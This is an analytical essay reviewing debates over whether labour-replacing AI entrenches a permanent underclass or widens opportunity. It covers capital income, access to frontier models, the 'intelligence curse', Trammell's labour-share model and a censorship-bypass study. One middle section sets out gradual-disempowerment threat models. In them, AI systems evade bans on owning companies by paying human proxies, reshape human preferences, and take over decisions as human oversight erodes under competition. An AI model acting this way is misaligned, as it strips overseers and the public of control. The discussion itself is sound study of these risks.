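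The history may support Rudolf more than it refutes him. The army promoted ordinary men because it needed them, and labour-replacing AI would remove that need. Chegg's collapse shows that a company's owners can lose their fortunes to AI, but it opened no obvious route to wealth for people who had none.

About a year after writing the essay, Rudolf complained that readers had misunderstood it. Many had debated whether to save money before AGI arrived, or how bad inequality between people would be, but he had meant to write about power, ambition and a society's ability to keep changing. He thinks moral and cultural progress often comes from outsiders who challenge the people on top, so a society in which outsiders always lost could stagnate even if everyone in it were rich. He had also told readers he would be sad if they responded by taking a job in finance. Sun's reporting suggests that many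 people in the industry concluded they should pursue money, since she found tech workers scrambling for lucrative AI jobs, some despite ethical doubts.

### People with two incomes

Rudolf treats owning capital and selling labour as separate sources of power, but many people at the top of American society now have both. Milanović and Gilman explain this shift by revisiting the political theorist James Burnham. In *The Managerial Revolution* (1941), he predicted that salaried managers would displace the owners of industry after the state took over the factories and handed them to the managers, leaving any surviving capitalists idle. The managers did rise, but by becoming owners themselves. An executive who receives shares as part of her pay, or invests savings from a large salary, belongs to both groups.

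Milanović and Gilman (2026) report in *La classe dominante ai tempi dell'intelligenza artificiale*, the Italian version of their essay, that *homoploutia*, the overlap of top wages and top capital income, covers about 2 to 2.5 per cent of people in Spain, Italy, Germany, the Netherlands and Sweden, compared with 3 per cent in the United States. The American group receives an average of $20,548 a person each year from capital, or about $82,000 for a family of four. Having both kinds of income insures the family, which can draw on its investments if a parent loses her job and still has its salaries if share prices fall.

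Labour-replacing AI would break this arrangement, because the salaries would disappear for good. Milanović and Gilman believe that a forty-year period in which the same people held the best jobs and received much of the financial income is ending. A family with $82,000 a year from capital and $300,000 in salaries would lose nearly four-fifths of its income if the salaries disappeared. To make up the loss, its capital income would have to grow to more than four and a half times its current level. A family of four among the top 1 per cent of capital earners, with about $400,000 a year from capital, would still be rich without working. AI would thus separate the members of today's upper class who could live on their capital from those who had needed their jobs.

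Most families would have little income from capital to fall back on. About 60 per cent of American households receive only a negligible amount, and in 2021 the share was 79 per cent in Spain, 93 per cent in Colombia and 96 per cent in Peru. Even if AI raised the return on capital fivefold, these households would still receive very little from it. Children in these households would also lose the usual way into the upper class, which is to earn a high salary and invest part of it.

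*Homoploutia*, a study of American incomes from 1950 to 2020, points out that economists have often assumed capitalists and workers are different people. If national income shifts from wages to profits, a household that earns both gets back as profits some of what it loses in wages. The shift would do most harm to households that earn only wages.

Milanović and Gilman say that *homoploutia*, the combination of high salaries and capital in the same hands, grew in the United States almost exactly in step with rising inequality and falling mobility. That doesn't prove that one caused the other, and economists disagree about whether American mobility has fallen at all. If this combination does hold outsiders back, AI would not help them by breaking it up, because it would do so by abolishing the high salaries, which are the part that outsiders can hope to get.

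### Who may use the strongest systems

The argument so far has assumed that anyone with enough money can hire the best AI. Ownership of the models creates a separate danger, which could affect the rich too. In *AI Lets Novices Catch Up While the Biggest Gains Flow to Capital*, the Australian economist and politician Leigh (2026) warns that a handful of companies could become toll roads across the economy. Only a few companies can afford to train the most capable models, so everyone else has to use those models on the owners' terms.

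A company in that position could charge more than most people can pay. It could also keep its strongest model for its own use, sell it only to approved customers, or forbid customers from using it to build rival products. Someone with $10 million would be rich by ordinary standards but still unable to compete. Some restrictions would have good reasons, such as preventing people from making weapons, but even these would let the company decide who may use the model and for what.

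*Agentic Inequality* (Sharp, Bilgin and colleagues, 2026) examines the consequences of unequal access to AI agents, which are systems that pursue a goal over many steps with little supervision. It divides access into availability, quality and quantity. Availability is whether a person can use an agent at all. Even an agent that is legal and on sale where she lives may be useless to her if it costs too much or works badly in her language.

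An agent's quality covers its intelligence, speed, reliability and behaviour, and which outside systems it can access. Sharp and colleagues expect intelligence and access to matter most for inequality. An agent that can't access a bank's systems or a company's database can only give advice, however intelligent it is. Banks, cloud companies and software platforms therefore have power over access even when they don't train models.

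Quantity is how many agents someone can run at once. More agents can try more approaches to a problem, and research that Sharp and colleagues cite finds larger gains on harder tasks. But very similar agents tend to repeat one another's work, which limits the advantage. Several cheap agents of different kinds may even do better than one expensive agent, which would help people who can't afford the best.

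AI agents differ from earlier technologies that spread unevenly, such as the internet, because a person with many agents has something closer to a staff than a tool, and because her agents may deal directly with other people's. If a tenant and a landlord both leave the rent negotiation to AI, the landlord's agents might study every lease in the city and test hundreds of offers in simulation, while the tenant's free agent reads only her own lease. The tenant may then do worse than if neither had used AI, even though she has a better assistant than any tenant had before.

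Such gaps could grow over time. A dominant company's data can make its agents better, which attracts more users, who supply more data. Poorer people may also come to depend more on their agents, because they have fewer alternatives when the service fails or the price goes up. But Sharp and colleagues don't treat this as inevitable. The price of running AI models has been falling, and a cheap agent may be good enough for most purposes. Anyone can download and run the trained parameters of an open-weight model, so its developer can't refuse a customer, though using the model well still requires compute and engineering skill. Good agents could even improve mobility if everyone had them, by coaching people and finding them opportunities they would otherwise miss.

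The access argument implies an end to mobility only if the leading companies stay ahead and withhold their best models. A company with close rivals would lose customers by doing this, so the danger is greatest if one company or a small group gets so far ahead that nobody else's model is a real substitute.

### Countries that own little of the technology

Countries could be in the same position as a person without capital. Leigh warns that cheap machine expertise threatens India and the Philippines, which have grown by selling services abroad. The economist Kenneth Rogoff asks in the Guardian whether AI will create a permanent underclass. According to Pulse Augur's *AI economy risks creating global underclass amid wealth disparity*, he sees this risk in regions that have no place in the AI supply chain, from India and Africa to Europe.

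Asterisk's *Beware the Permanent Periphery* contrasts this with the outlook for Americans. It argues that a permanent American underclass is unlikely, partly because companies and politicians would act to calm the public, and partly because Americans could benefit from AI even if it badly disrupted their jobs. A Filipino call-centre worker has no vote in the country whose companies replaced her with AI, and no claim on the taxes they pay there. Emigration has long been one of the surest ways for a poor person to earn more, but it would not help her much, since rich countries admit foreign workers largely because their employers need labour.

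## The case that even the owners would lose control

In the scenarios where populations become passive or wealth stops changing hands, the companies that sell the entertainment or the families that own the machines remain in charge. Theorists of gradual disempowerment expect them to lose control too, even if no AI system ever rebels. In *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz warns that the process could take just a few years and is gradual only compared with a sudden takeover.

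### Why institutions serve people

Kulveit and colleagues build their argument from six claims:

1. Economies, governments and other large institutions mostly give people what they want, but nothing guarantees that they always will.
2. People keep institutions that way explicitly, by voting and by choosing what to buy, and implicitly, because institutions need human work and thought.
3. If AI takes over the work and the thinking, both kinds of control weaken, and institutions may drift away from what people want.
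4. Institutions already reward some things that harm people, and AI may pursue those rewards more effectively than people do.
5. Losing control of one institution makes it harder to keep control of the others.
6. Enough of these losses would leave people unable to command resources or influence events, and perhaps unable to survive.

Implicit control is easy to overlook because every society so far has had it. The dictatorships in Harari's account paid for schools and hospitals because they needed workers and soldiers, even though nobody could vote them out. People can also refuse to cooperate. A president who ignores an election result needs soldiers and officials to go along with it.

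Explicit control therefore depends partly on implicit control. Customers need money to influence companies, and most of them earn it by working. A vote also has little effect if the losing side can govern without anyone's help.

### Richer, but with less influence

Kulveit and colleagues distinguish relative from absolute disempowerment. In the economy, relative disempowerment means that people control a shrinking share of resources, even if they are getting richer. Suppose people receive all the income of an economy that produces $100 trillion a year. If AI then raises production to $10,000 trillion and people's share falls to 5 per cent, they receive $500 trillion, five times as much as before, but their spending directs only a twentieth of the economy.

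Disempowerment becomes absolute when people can no longer get what they need. In the same example, AI-run companies might want the land and electricity that people use for farms and homes. If the price of land rose tenfold while people's incomes rose fivefold, they could afford only half as much land as before.

A state could also provide excellent hospitals and pensions while its citizens had no say in its decisions. Their disempowerment would then be relative, and it would become absolute if the state stopped meeting their needs or began to treat them as an obstacle.

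People might try to use their remaining power in one area to protect themselves in another, for instance by electing a government that protects human jobs. But companies that profit from replacing workers could spend some of those profits on lobbying and changing public opinion. If they succeeded, they would replace more workers and have more to spend on the next campaign. Culture could make things worse if AI-made media persuaded people to hand over more decisions. In *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, Davidson disputes other parts of the argument but accepts that AI could remove the old limit on how far a culture can harm its own people.

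### States that don't need their citizens

In a note added to the original version of his essay, *By default, capital will matter more than ever after AGI*, Rudolf says that part of his main point is the fear that states would neglect people they no longer needed. He develops the idea under his full name, Rudolf Laine, in a paper with Luke Drago. *The Intelligence Curse* (Drago and Laine, 2025) argues that governments and large companies look after ordinary people for two reasons. People bring in money, through taxes or profits, and they can threaten those in power, through elections or revolt. A government that pays for a school gets a more productive taxpayer, and a technology company that gives its programmers free meals keeps them from joining a rival.

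The intelligence curse is the loss of these incentives once AI produces the money. Drago and Laine compare it to the resource curse, in which countries rich in oil or minerals tend to grow more slowly and have more poverty than countries with more varied economies. A government that lives off oil has little financial reason to educate its people. In 2022, corporate taxes supplied 11.5 per cent of government revenue in the average member of the OECD, a group of mostly rich democracies. Oil supplies about 30 per cent of government revenue in Norway and 75 per cent in Saudi Arabia. Drago and Laine suggest that the curse will have taken hold when other countries depend on AI companies to a similar extent.

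Oil doesn't determine how a state treats its people, however. Norway, which was a stable democracy before it found oil, shares the proceeds widely. Oman and Equatorial Guinea both had autocratic rulers and, from 1995 to 2014, similar resource incomes of slightly above $8,000 a person. Yet between 1971 and 2010, deaths of young children fell from 159 to 9 per thousand births in Oman, and only from 263 to 109 in Equatorial Guinea. The political scientists Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog, whom Drago and Laine quote, argue that rulers spend more on welfare when they feel more threatened.

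Drago and Laine expect AI to be worse than oil in this respect. An oil state still needs people to run its ministries and fill its army, and those people could turn against the ruler. AI and robots could replace them. Oil also runs out eventually, which gives a far-sighted ruler a reason to educate the population, whereas AI keeps improving.

David Duvenaud, one of Kulveit's co-authors, told Robert Wiblin in an interview that "life can only get so bad when you're needed." Duvenaud thinks liberal democracy is more a result of competition than of moral progress, because countries that educated their citizens and gave them political power built stronger armies and economies. Mowshowitz thinks taxes matter less, since people who pay little tax can still vote. He thinks people's leverage comes mainly from their work and their ability to rebel, which have restrained even dictators.

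The paper *Position* (2026) urges governments to tax the use of AI before they lose the incentive to help their citizens. It overstates the precedent by claiming that most people in countries such as Oman live in abject poverty, which is hard to reconcile with the fall in child deaths there. The tax would pay for people's support, but a government that relied on it for revenue could depend even less on their work.

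Drago and Laine expect the organisations that benefit to remain under human control "at least for a while", but they also describe how owners might lose control of a company. In their scenario, AI replaces junior employees first, then managers, and finally, in a few companies, the chief executive, because the board finds that human managers make the results worse. They call this last stage their most speculative, and think that people might keep an advantage in long-term planning and local knowledge for years. If AI did replace the chief executive too, the owner would have no human employee who could tell her whether the company's reports were true.

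### Why shares, land and weapons might not protect the rich

Borretti (2026), in *No-One Escapes the Permanent Underclass*, argues that buying shares in AI companies won't save anyone. He assumes that labour-replacing AI has arrived and pictures society as a pyramid, with AI-run industry at the bottom, the state at the top and a thin layer of wealthy owners between them. The owners do no necessary work. Old aristocracies supplied the army with officers, but in this scenario machines could plan and fight the wars.

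The owners' wealth would consist of legal claims that the state enforces. In a war for survival, the state might want their factories and aircraft, and Borretti expects that it would seize them if the owners objected. Generals and politicians would take over a missile company's board, and the AI that runs the company would go back to building missiles. Land would be no safer than shares, because the state enforces title to both. The owners couldn't defend themselves either, since states don't let companies own nuclear weapons or fighter jets and would be unlikely to let them own autonomous weapons.

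Governments today have a good reason to respect property. People who expect the state to take what they earn invest and work less, which hurts the whole economy. Borretti argues that obedient AI would work just as hard for a state that seized it. If he is right, making AI obedient would remove one of its owners' main protections.

Rome provides a partial precedent. Wealthy landowners in the western empire reduced many free farmers to dependent tenants, whom the law eventually tied to the land. But by about the eighth century, military and church elites had replaced the old senatorial class. Some senatorial families survived by joining the new elites, but the class as a whole lost control of the underclass it had helped create. Great wealth could also be dangerous during a struggle for power. When the general Sulla won a civil war in 82 BC, he published lists of enemies to be killed and seized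 their property.

Seizing the companies only moves power from one group of people to another. The generals in Borretti's example are still human, as were the people who replaced the Roman senators. For everyone to lose control, the state's own leaders must lose it too, and Borretti expects military competition to bring this about. Human leaders need sleep and have only a fraction of the information their AI systems have. A state whose AI can order a counter-attack on its own has an advantage over one that must first wake its president, so its rivals would have to copy it. The leaders would end up choosing from lists of options written by machines that could predict their choices.

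Borretti's argument therefore relies heavily on war, or at least the fear of it. It also depends on the claim that rich people have little political power, which he admits he probably can't prove in one essay. Owners who supplied the state with its AI might have more influence than the Roman senators did. He also concedes that people might keep some productive roles, and that an economy where people and AI worked together might do better than one run by AI alone.

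### Economists' assumptions about property

Kulveit (2026) similarly objects, in *Post-AGI economics as if nothing ever happens*, that most models of an economy with advanced AI assume secure property rights. Ownership is often an entry in a database, and it matters only if a state is able and willing to enforce it. Predicting how much shareholders will own in fifty years therefore also requires, at least implicitly, a prediction about politics.

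The usual division between capital and labour may also stop making sense. A tractor is capital because someone can own it and it makes few decisions, while a farmer is labour because she makes decisions, learns new tasks and belongs to nobody. AI systems could make decisions and learn like the farmer, but companies could mass-produce them like tractors. People might own them, or they might own themselves. If they had their own goals and money to spend on them, part of the economy would produce for AI consumers, whereas standard models assume that all production ultimately serves people.

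Economists also usually take people's preferences as given, but AI could change them. Kulveit compares humans among far more capable AI systems to a five-year-old among adults, who can change what the child wants by explaining, persuading or choosing what to show her. People could keep all their money and still spend it on whatever these systems had led them to want.

Kulveit uses a calculation to show the danger of relying on many assumptions. If a forecast depends on ten assumptions and each has a 60 per cent chance of being right, the chance that all ten are right is 0.6¹⁰, or about 0.6 per cent. This holds only if the assumptions are independent, and the chance would be higher if secure property, stable law and obedient AI tend to occur together. The same arithmetic applies to gradual disempowerment, which also needs several things to go wrong.

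### Would obedient AI keep its owners in power?

In an online debate with Kulveit and colleagues, critics objected that an owner whose AI did what she wanted could ask it whether she was about to lose control and tell it to prevent that. One argued that shareholders, board members and politicians wouldn't need to cooperate, because each would try to protect their own power and some would succeed. The result might be extreme inequality or a dictatorship, but people would still be in control.

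Those on Kulveit's side reply that the most powerful AI systems may obey institutions rather than individuals. Suppose a billionaire sets up a foundation to advance science and lets AI run it, with instructions to reinvest all its income. The AI follows the instructions perfectly. If the billionaire later changes her mind or dies, the foundation will keep getting richer without answering to anyone. Kulveit and colleagues think presidents and chief executives already serve their institutions more than they direct them.

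Proponents of this view cite the British monarchy as an example of formal power with little real control. Officials still collect taxes in the king's name, but he has almost no say in how the government spends them. Critics answer that kings noticed when they were losing power. Parliament's supporters executed Charles I in 1649, and James II lost his throne in 1688. The comparison may therefore be better evidence that owners would lose control in an open struggle than that they would lose it gradually without noticing.

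Competition is a more serious problem for the owner. Checking an AI's decisions takes time, and an owner who insists on it may fall behind one who doesn't. How far behind depends on whether checking delays growth once or slows it every year. Suppose two companies start at the same size, and the one that lets AI decide everything grows by 30 per cent a year. If checking makes the other company start growing a year later but at the same rate, that company will always have about 43 per cent of their combined wealth. If checking instead reduces its growth to 25 per cent every year, its share will fall to 12 per cent after 50 years and about 2 per cent after 100.

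The critics expect something like a single delay, lasting until an owner has an AI she can trust. After that, she could let it make all her decisions and lose nothing by it. Mowshowitz expects a continuing delay, because people would remain the slowest part of any process that had to wait for them. One of the paper's authors conceded in the debate that AI loyal to individuals might be enough, and said the main question was how much rivals would have to give up to agree to limits. Good advice might not solve this, because an owner could understand exactly where the race was leading and still be unable to stop her competitors.

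### Handing over decisions without losing control

Owners today delegate without losing control. Most shareholders know little about what their companies do each day, but they still receive the profits. According to Mowshowitz, the economist Tyler Cowen responded to the paper by assuming that people will own all AI systems and therefore control them. Mowshowitz disagrees because he expects many people to set up AI systems to act independently, which would often be the most efficient way to use them.

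*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) counts delegation as permanent disempowerment only if people lose both their influence and every realistic way of getting it back. By this test, a pilot who turns on the autopilot keeps control as long as she can turn it off and still knows how to fly. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) goes further and argues that humanity might keep control of the things it cares about without directly controlling AI at all.

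Owners would still have control if they could dismiss an AI and find another way to run the company, but that may become difficult. Shareholders can now rely on auditors, courts and rival managers who understand the business and have their own reasons to expose a fraud. If AI did all of those jobs too, owners would have to use some AI systems to check others and trust that the checkers were independent. Owners might also keep the legal right to switch off an AI but be unable to survive without it, because it supplied their food and defended their country.

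### Is losing influence a harm?

Some argue that it need not be bad for people to lose most of their influence. European aristocrats lost much of their relative power during the industrial revolution, yet many lived comfortably, and most other people became better off. Humans might live off their property, as retired people do, and trade with AI systems that wanted different things. The law could protect humans from AI systems, as it protects each person today from the much greater combined strength of everyone else. Those who hold this view also argue that if AI systems have feelings and interests, people have no special right to run everything.

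The comparison leaves out some advantages the aristocrats had. They lived among other humans who needed similar food and housing, and they could take jobs when their rents fell. People who lived only on investments would also become relatively poorer if AI systems invested more successfully than they did. The law protects individuals now because enough people have the power and a reason to uphold it. Nobody has shown why AI systems would keep upholding laws that protected humans, especially if those laws became expensive.

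Comfort might not make up for the loss of control. Borretti imagines a cage so big that its inhabitants can't see the bars, and objects that they still couldn't leave it. An aristocrat who lost his seat in government could at least vote, campaign or write against the new order. Humans would have no such options if they lost their collective agency, however well the machines treated them. Someone who cares only about welfare may accept that, but someone who values self-government will still count it as a loss.

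### Would people let it happen?

In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Jedlička (2026) argues that people are unlikely to accept this future passively. He criticises Kulveit and colleagues for describing the feedback that worsens disempowerment but not the feedback that might slow it, such as protest and organised resistance. People respond to what they believe is coming as well as to what has happened, much as depositors can ruin a sound bank by rushing to withdraw their money. The expectation of powerful AI could therefore cause major political conflict before the technology arrives.

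Kulveit and colleagues propose responses including a progressive tax on AI revenue, limits on AI systems' ownership of assets and human oversight of important decisions. Mowshowitz doubts that such rules would hold. An AI barred from owning a company could pay a person to act as the owner, and a human supervisor who kept overruling a more capable machine might soon lose her job. Countries would also be tempted to relax the rules to get ahead of their rivals. Jedlička's objection is a reason to think a smooth decline is less likely, but resistance could still fail, or succeed in only some countries.

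## The case that AI will widen opportunity

Some optimists expect people to keep selling their work, either because AI will make them more capable or because customers will want to deal with a human. Others accept that wages may disappear but argue that ordinary people would still be rich, free and able to displace those above them.

### When expertise becomes cheap

Many people can't move up today because expertise takes years and a lot of money to acquire. The labour economist David Autor (2024) thinks AI could change that. With a good diagnostic system, for example, a nurse might make some decisions that only doctors make now. Autor argues that AI will change the value of human expertise without ending work. He expects rich countries to run out of workers before they run out of jobs unless immigration rises a lot, since everyone who will turn 30 in 2053 is already alive.

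This argument assumes that a trained person must still work with the AI. If the AI improves until anyone can follow its advice, the nurse's training loses value along with the doctor's. A shortage of workers also gives employers a reason to buy machines. In *Beyond Job Displacement*, Autor and Thompson (2026) consider futures ranging from gradual automation to the complete obsolescence of human labour.

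The technology writer swyx argues in *The only Permanent Underclass are the ones who believe it is permanent* that AI increases movement between classes. He accepts that gaps will widen, citing AI researchers at Meta, some of whom earn $500,000 a year while others earn more than $25 million. But he says people can now learn English or programming faster than ever and run a company entirely online, and tiny teams with AI agents can outproduce conventional programmers. He expects success to depend more on initiative and less on IQ.

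Most of swyx's examples show that AI makes it easier to start something, not that it makes it easier to get ahead. If a million people can each build an app in a weekend, few of them will make a living from it. An outsider gets ahead only if the tools help her more than they help people who already have money and customers, and studies of novices at work give some evidence on whether they do. Rudolf could accept all of swyx's examples for now, since he expects investors to stop needing founders only later. Initiative is also the quality that Danaher fears AI will erode.

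Cheap expertise could also help people bargain. In *Coasean Bargaining at Scale*, Séb Krier, who works on AI policy at Google DeepMind, imagines everyone having an AI agent that negotiates for them. He writes that legal work that costs $10,000 today might cost pennies, and that 10,000 residents near a factory could instantly form a group and name their price for accepting more pollution. Governments could give poorer people vouchers for agents, similar to Sweden's school vouchers.

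Krier's scheme would work even if nobody had a job, provided people had rights that others wanted to buy. He concedes that a poor farmer might sell a factory the right to pollute his land at a low price because he needs the cash. Krier would therefore settle some questions by equal votes, regardless of what people could pay. The factory would also have agents, which might be better than the farmer's.

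### New work after farming

Ben Thompson, who writes the technology newsletter Stratechery, bases his optimism on history. His article *AI and the Human Condition* is a reply to *Capital in the 22nd Century*, in which the economist Philip Trammell and the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel argue that once machines fully replace labour, nearly everything will eventually belong to the families who were richest at that moment and who save the most. Thompson points out that 81 per cent of Americans worked in agriculture in 1810 and only 1 per cent did two centuries later. Machines took over farm work, food became cheap, and people moved into better-paid work that nobody in 1810 could have imagined, with podcasting as Thompson's example.

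Falling prices help explain how this happened. Computers do an enormous amount of work, but AI Frontiers' *How AI Could Benefit Workers, Even If It Displaces Most Jobs* notes that households spend far more on restaurant meals than on computers and software, because computation costs almost nothing. When machines make one thing cheap, people spend the savings on other things that somebody has to produce.

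New jobs went to people in the past because machines could do only some kinds of work. *The Economics of Transformative AI*, a talk, describes job creation as a pattern from the period when humans were the bottleneck, and says no economic law guarantees it. *On Comparative Advantage and AGI* compares human workers to horses, which people still keep for entertainment, but in far smaller numbers than before the car.

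The economist Noah Smith explains in Noahpinion's *Plentiful, high-paying jobs in the age of AI* that comparative advantage could, but won't necessarily, let people keep their jobs even if AI were better at all of them. Suppose the chips that could do an hour of a bookkeeper's work would earn $500 if they designed drugs instead. Their owner would do better to hire a bookkeeper at any hourly wage below $500. But that ceiling on her wage depends on chips staying scarce. In the model in *We Won't be Missed* (Restrepo, 2025), wages settle at what the computing power needed to replace a worker could earn elsewhere. If chips became so plentiful that the next hour of computing earned only $2, her wage would fall towards $2.

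### Would people pay for a human?

Thompson also expects people to want other people even when a machine does the job better. He argues that a suitor won't impress anyone with a flawless gift that a robot made, and that plentiful AI art will make human art more valuable.

The economist Alex Imas calls this part of the economy the relational sector, which he defined on the Dwarkesh Podcast as goods and services whose value comes partly from a human's involvement. His essay *What will be scarce?* (MIT FutureTech, 2026) opens with Starbucks, which spent several years automating its cafés, decided this had been a mistake and began hiring more baristas per shop. The company's chief executive credited handwritten notes on cups, but also ceramic cups and better seats, so the example doesn't show how much the baristas themselves contributed. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) quotes Imas's broader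 finding that people shift their spending towards things with a human element as they get richer, such as tutors who know their children or doctors who make house calls.

Trammell took the objection seriously enough to model it in Forethought's *Is labor a luxury in the long run?* (2026). He supposes that a person's satisfaction is

u = 10(1 − e⁻ᴷ) + (1 − e⁻ᴸ),

where K is the amount of machine-made goods she consumes and L the amount of human services. Machines can give her up to 10 units of satisfaction and humans at most 1, so she has only a mild taste for human service. Now fix L at 1, since there is only so much human time, and let K grow. If prices reflect the value of one more unit of each, workers receive about 9 per cent of all spending when K is 1, 52 per cent when K is 5 and 99 per cent when K is 10. By then she has nearly all the satisfaction that machines can provide, and another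 doubling of their output is worth almost nothing to her.

Even so, Trammell expects labour's share of income to approach zero in the long run. Natural beaches and historical artefacts will stay scarce too, so their owners will receive part of what people spend. People may never get enough of some things that machines supply, such as extra years of life. In a war or a lawsuit, each side needs more machinery than its opponent, so neither ever has enough.

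Time may be a bigger obstacle. A concert takes up an evening even if the ticket is free, and Trammell thinks people who prefer driverless taxis wouldn't take one with a driver even at no charge. In a second version of his model, people buy no human services once time spent with machines is more enjoyable than time spent with a person. The superstimuli that Kulveit and colleagues describe could therefore destroy the jobs Thompson is counting on. The objection is weaker for love and friendship, where many people would regard a machine as no substitute.

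To preserve mobility, people's preference for work done by humans would also have to support a great many workers. Trammell notes that wages in arts, entertainment and recreation are less than 0.6 per cent of American GDP, and that a few star performers could take most of what labour earns in future. Other relational jobs may go to people with the right connections. Asterisk's *After Work, We'll Have Each Other* jokes that knowing the right people will matter most once everyone "knows everything anyway". If so, children of well-connected parents would have a large advantage.

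### A small share of an enormous fortune

Scott Alexander's argument does not depend on wages. In *You Have Only X Years To Escape Permanent Moon Ownership*, published on Astral Codex Ten, he teases well-off people in Silicon Valley who fear missing their last chance to get rich. Dario Amodei has pledged to give away 10 per cent of his wealth, so Alexander writes that the worst they can expect is to own a moon in one of Amodei's galaxies.

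Astral Codex Ten's *Open Thread 415* calculates how much of a larger economy would have to be shared out to maintain today's standard of living. If the economy grows a hundredfold, 1 per cent of it will equal today's whole economy, so sharing out that 1 per cent could keep everyone as well off as they are now. Sharing out 10 per cent would make people ten times richer on average. After millionfold growth, 0.0001 per cent would be enough to maintain today's standard. Americans already redistribute about 2 per cent of income through charity and 25 per cent through government. Even without receiving any gifts, anyone with $25,000 in shares that grew with the economy would have $2.5 million after hundredfold growth.

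Alexander admits that people in the first industries AI disrupts, perhaps a great many of them, may have a very bad time before this growth arrives. He also regards rule by a few oligarchs as a serious danger to freedom, whatever it does to incomes. He and Rudolf therefore disagree less than they seem to, because Rudolf also expected most people to be comfortable, and his worry was about power.

Alexander thinks the remaining gaps might hurt some people's pride, for instance if a neighbour's moon were 20 per cent bigger, but he points out that Dolly Parton and Malala Yousafzai have status that has nothing to do with being the richest. In his earlier reply to Rudolf, he suggested that plutocrats might live on planets of their own, so that most people would never meet anyone much richer than themselves. New gaps could also open among people living on a basic income. If investments briefly returned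 a thousandfold in a year, a person who saved half of a $50,000 basic income would have $25 million a year later, while her neighbour who had spent it all would have nothing. That would be real social mobility, though it wouldn't lift her to the level of people who had started with billions.

Critics doubt that ownership would survive long enough for any of this to happen. *On Owning Galaxies* calls it a failure of imagination to expect that today's shares will still entitle people to anything after superintelligence. Thompson likewise finds it odd to assume that humans would still control such powerful AI and that the property law of 2025 would still apply to it. Owners would also have to give across borders to reach what Asterisk calls the permanent periphery, and people who live on gifts depend on the giver's heirs being generous too.

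### Law and votes as separate sources of power

Krier wants the state to guarantee property, contracts and constitutional rights, and he doesn't think the law merely serves whoever has the most capital. He expects AI to make the state harder to corrupt. Software could audit public spending continuously, and a billionaire who wanted to close a public beach would have to make an open offer to everyone who used it.

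In *Liberalism Forever*, Goldstein and Salib (2026) give a fuller defence of democracy. They compare today's pessimists to Karl Marx, who identified real pressures on wages in early industrial society but did not foresee how markets and elected governments would respond. They also reject the comparison between AI and oil. A Gulf state owns its oil and needs few citizens to sell it. If private citizens owned the AI, the government would depend on them for taxes, and they could withhold production, much as workers do when they strike.

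That would give power to the owners. Goldstein and Salib rely on elections to give everyone else power. A leader who needs a majority has to offer something to most voters, and if one company owned all the AI, voters could easily elect a government that seized it or regulated it heavily. This would hold even if human labour were worthless, as long as votes still decided who governs. Drago and Laine doubt that they would, because a government with machine soldiers and officials could ignore election results.

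Democracy is not secure even now. According to an essay published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, just over a quarter of humanity lives in a democracy, down from almost half in 2016. Much of that drop probably comes from India, which some researchers stopped counting as a democracy during those years. Krier is less confident in a paper with two co-authors, *AGI, Governments, and Free Societies* (Bullock, Hammond and Krier, 2025), which warns that AI could produce either a despotic state or one too weak to hold private power in check.

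### Elites that lost their place

Ruling groups have often been wrong to think themselves safe. In the Bronze Age, only a small class of warriors could afford bronze weapons and chariots. Ironworking then made it possible to arm much of the population, and *The Intelligence Curse* reports that power spread and economic inequality fell. Goldstein and Salib add that Standard Oil and U.S. Steel once had enormous advantages but do not dominate world markets now. Alexander notes that IBM did not profit the most from the computing revolution, nor did Yahoo from the internet.

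These cases support the claim that today's leading AI companies may not keep their lead. They are less encouraging for people without capital. Armies needed ordinary men to carry iron weapons, and Britain later needed new officers, but AI that replaces labour would remove the need for such people. A company can also decline without ruining its owners. When the American government broke up Standard Oil in 1911, John D. Rockefeller kept shares in the successor companies and became richer.

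### Boredom and earlier alarms

Optimists have a separate answer to the fear that AI will make people passive: earlier media raised similar fears. In the late eighteenth century, German critics warned that a "reading mania" would leave novel readers idle and unfit for ordinary life. In 1954 the American psychiatrist Fredric Wertham blamed comic books for juvenile delinquency, and a historian who later examined his papers found that he had distorted his evidence. Television and video games provoked similar alarms. In each case most people fitted the new entertainment into lives that still included work, friends and politics. Free Systems' *Building Political Superintelligence* says the printing press even helped to solve some of the problems it had caused, and expects AI to give every citizen expert political help.

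Critics have exaggerated before, and people have adapted to new media over decades, but that record can't show that they would adapt as well to stories that AI tailors to each person.

Some evidence suggests that AI-generated entertainment bores people. Thompson observed that Sora, OpenAI's app for AI-generated video, had fallen to 59th place in Apple's App Store, behind more than ten social apps whose content is made mainly by humans. This supports his view that people want people. But social apps also use AI to choose what each user sees, so someone who rejects AI-generated videos can still spend the whole evening on her phone.

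Krier thinks competition will protect users, because they will quickly abandon "parasitic" agents that don't serve them if switching is very easy. That protection works well for an agent that books bad flights, but less well for a companion the user loves or an app they keep opening every night even though they regret it the next morning.

If people keep their initiative, an end to compulsory work would give them time that only the rich have had until now. They could study, look after their parents, make art or attend council meetings they now miss because of work. To do this they would need a secure income, but not a job. Danaher accepts that some people would use their freedom this way, but he disagrees with the optimists about how many.

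## Does entertainment make citizens passive?

No one has yet observed what most people in a society would do with more free time and AI-made entertainment. But older media reached some people years before others, and researchers have used those gaps to measure how entertainment affects people's work, votes and interest in politics.

Comparing heavy viewers with light ones reveals little about whether television makes people passive. People who watch five hours a day may lose interest in politics because of television, or they may watch that much because politics never interested them. Researchers therefore study cases in which chance decides who gets the entertainment. Sometimes they assign it at random themselves, and sometimes they compare a town that receives a broadcast with a nearby town where a hill blocks the signal.

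### Uncensored internet for Beijing students

The Chinese government blocks many foreign news sites. If it controls people mainly as Orwell described, they should rush to those sites once they have access, whereas Huxley's account suggests they won't bother. Chen and Yang (2019), in *The Impact of Media Censorship*, tested this with about 1,800 university students in Beijing. They gave a randomly chosen group a free 18-month subscription to software that bypasses the block. The software normally cost $25 a month and took less than a minute to set up.

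Nearly half of the students in China who were given software to bypass internet censorship never used it. Among those who received only the software, fewer than 5 per cent used it to read foreign news, according to *Does Bypassing Internet Censorship in China Change Individual Beliefs, Attitudes, and Behaviors?*, a summary by SCCEI, a Stanford research centre. Among students whose browsing the researchers could see, about 77 per cent of the men and 62 per cent of the women used it to look at pornography at least once, although the user agreement stated that the server logged their visits.

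Chen and Yang also encouraged some students to visit foreign news sites. For two months they sent newsletters about the sites. Over the next two they set four short quizzes, each worth $2.50, with answers that students could find through the front page of the New York Times's Chinese edition. These students' time on that site rose from almost nothing to 5.6 minutes a week. After the payments stopped, their time on foreign news sites stayed 435 per cent higher. About 23 per cent paid to keep the software when the free subscription ended.

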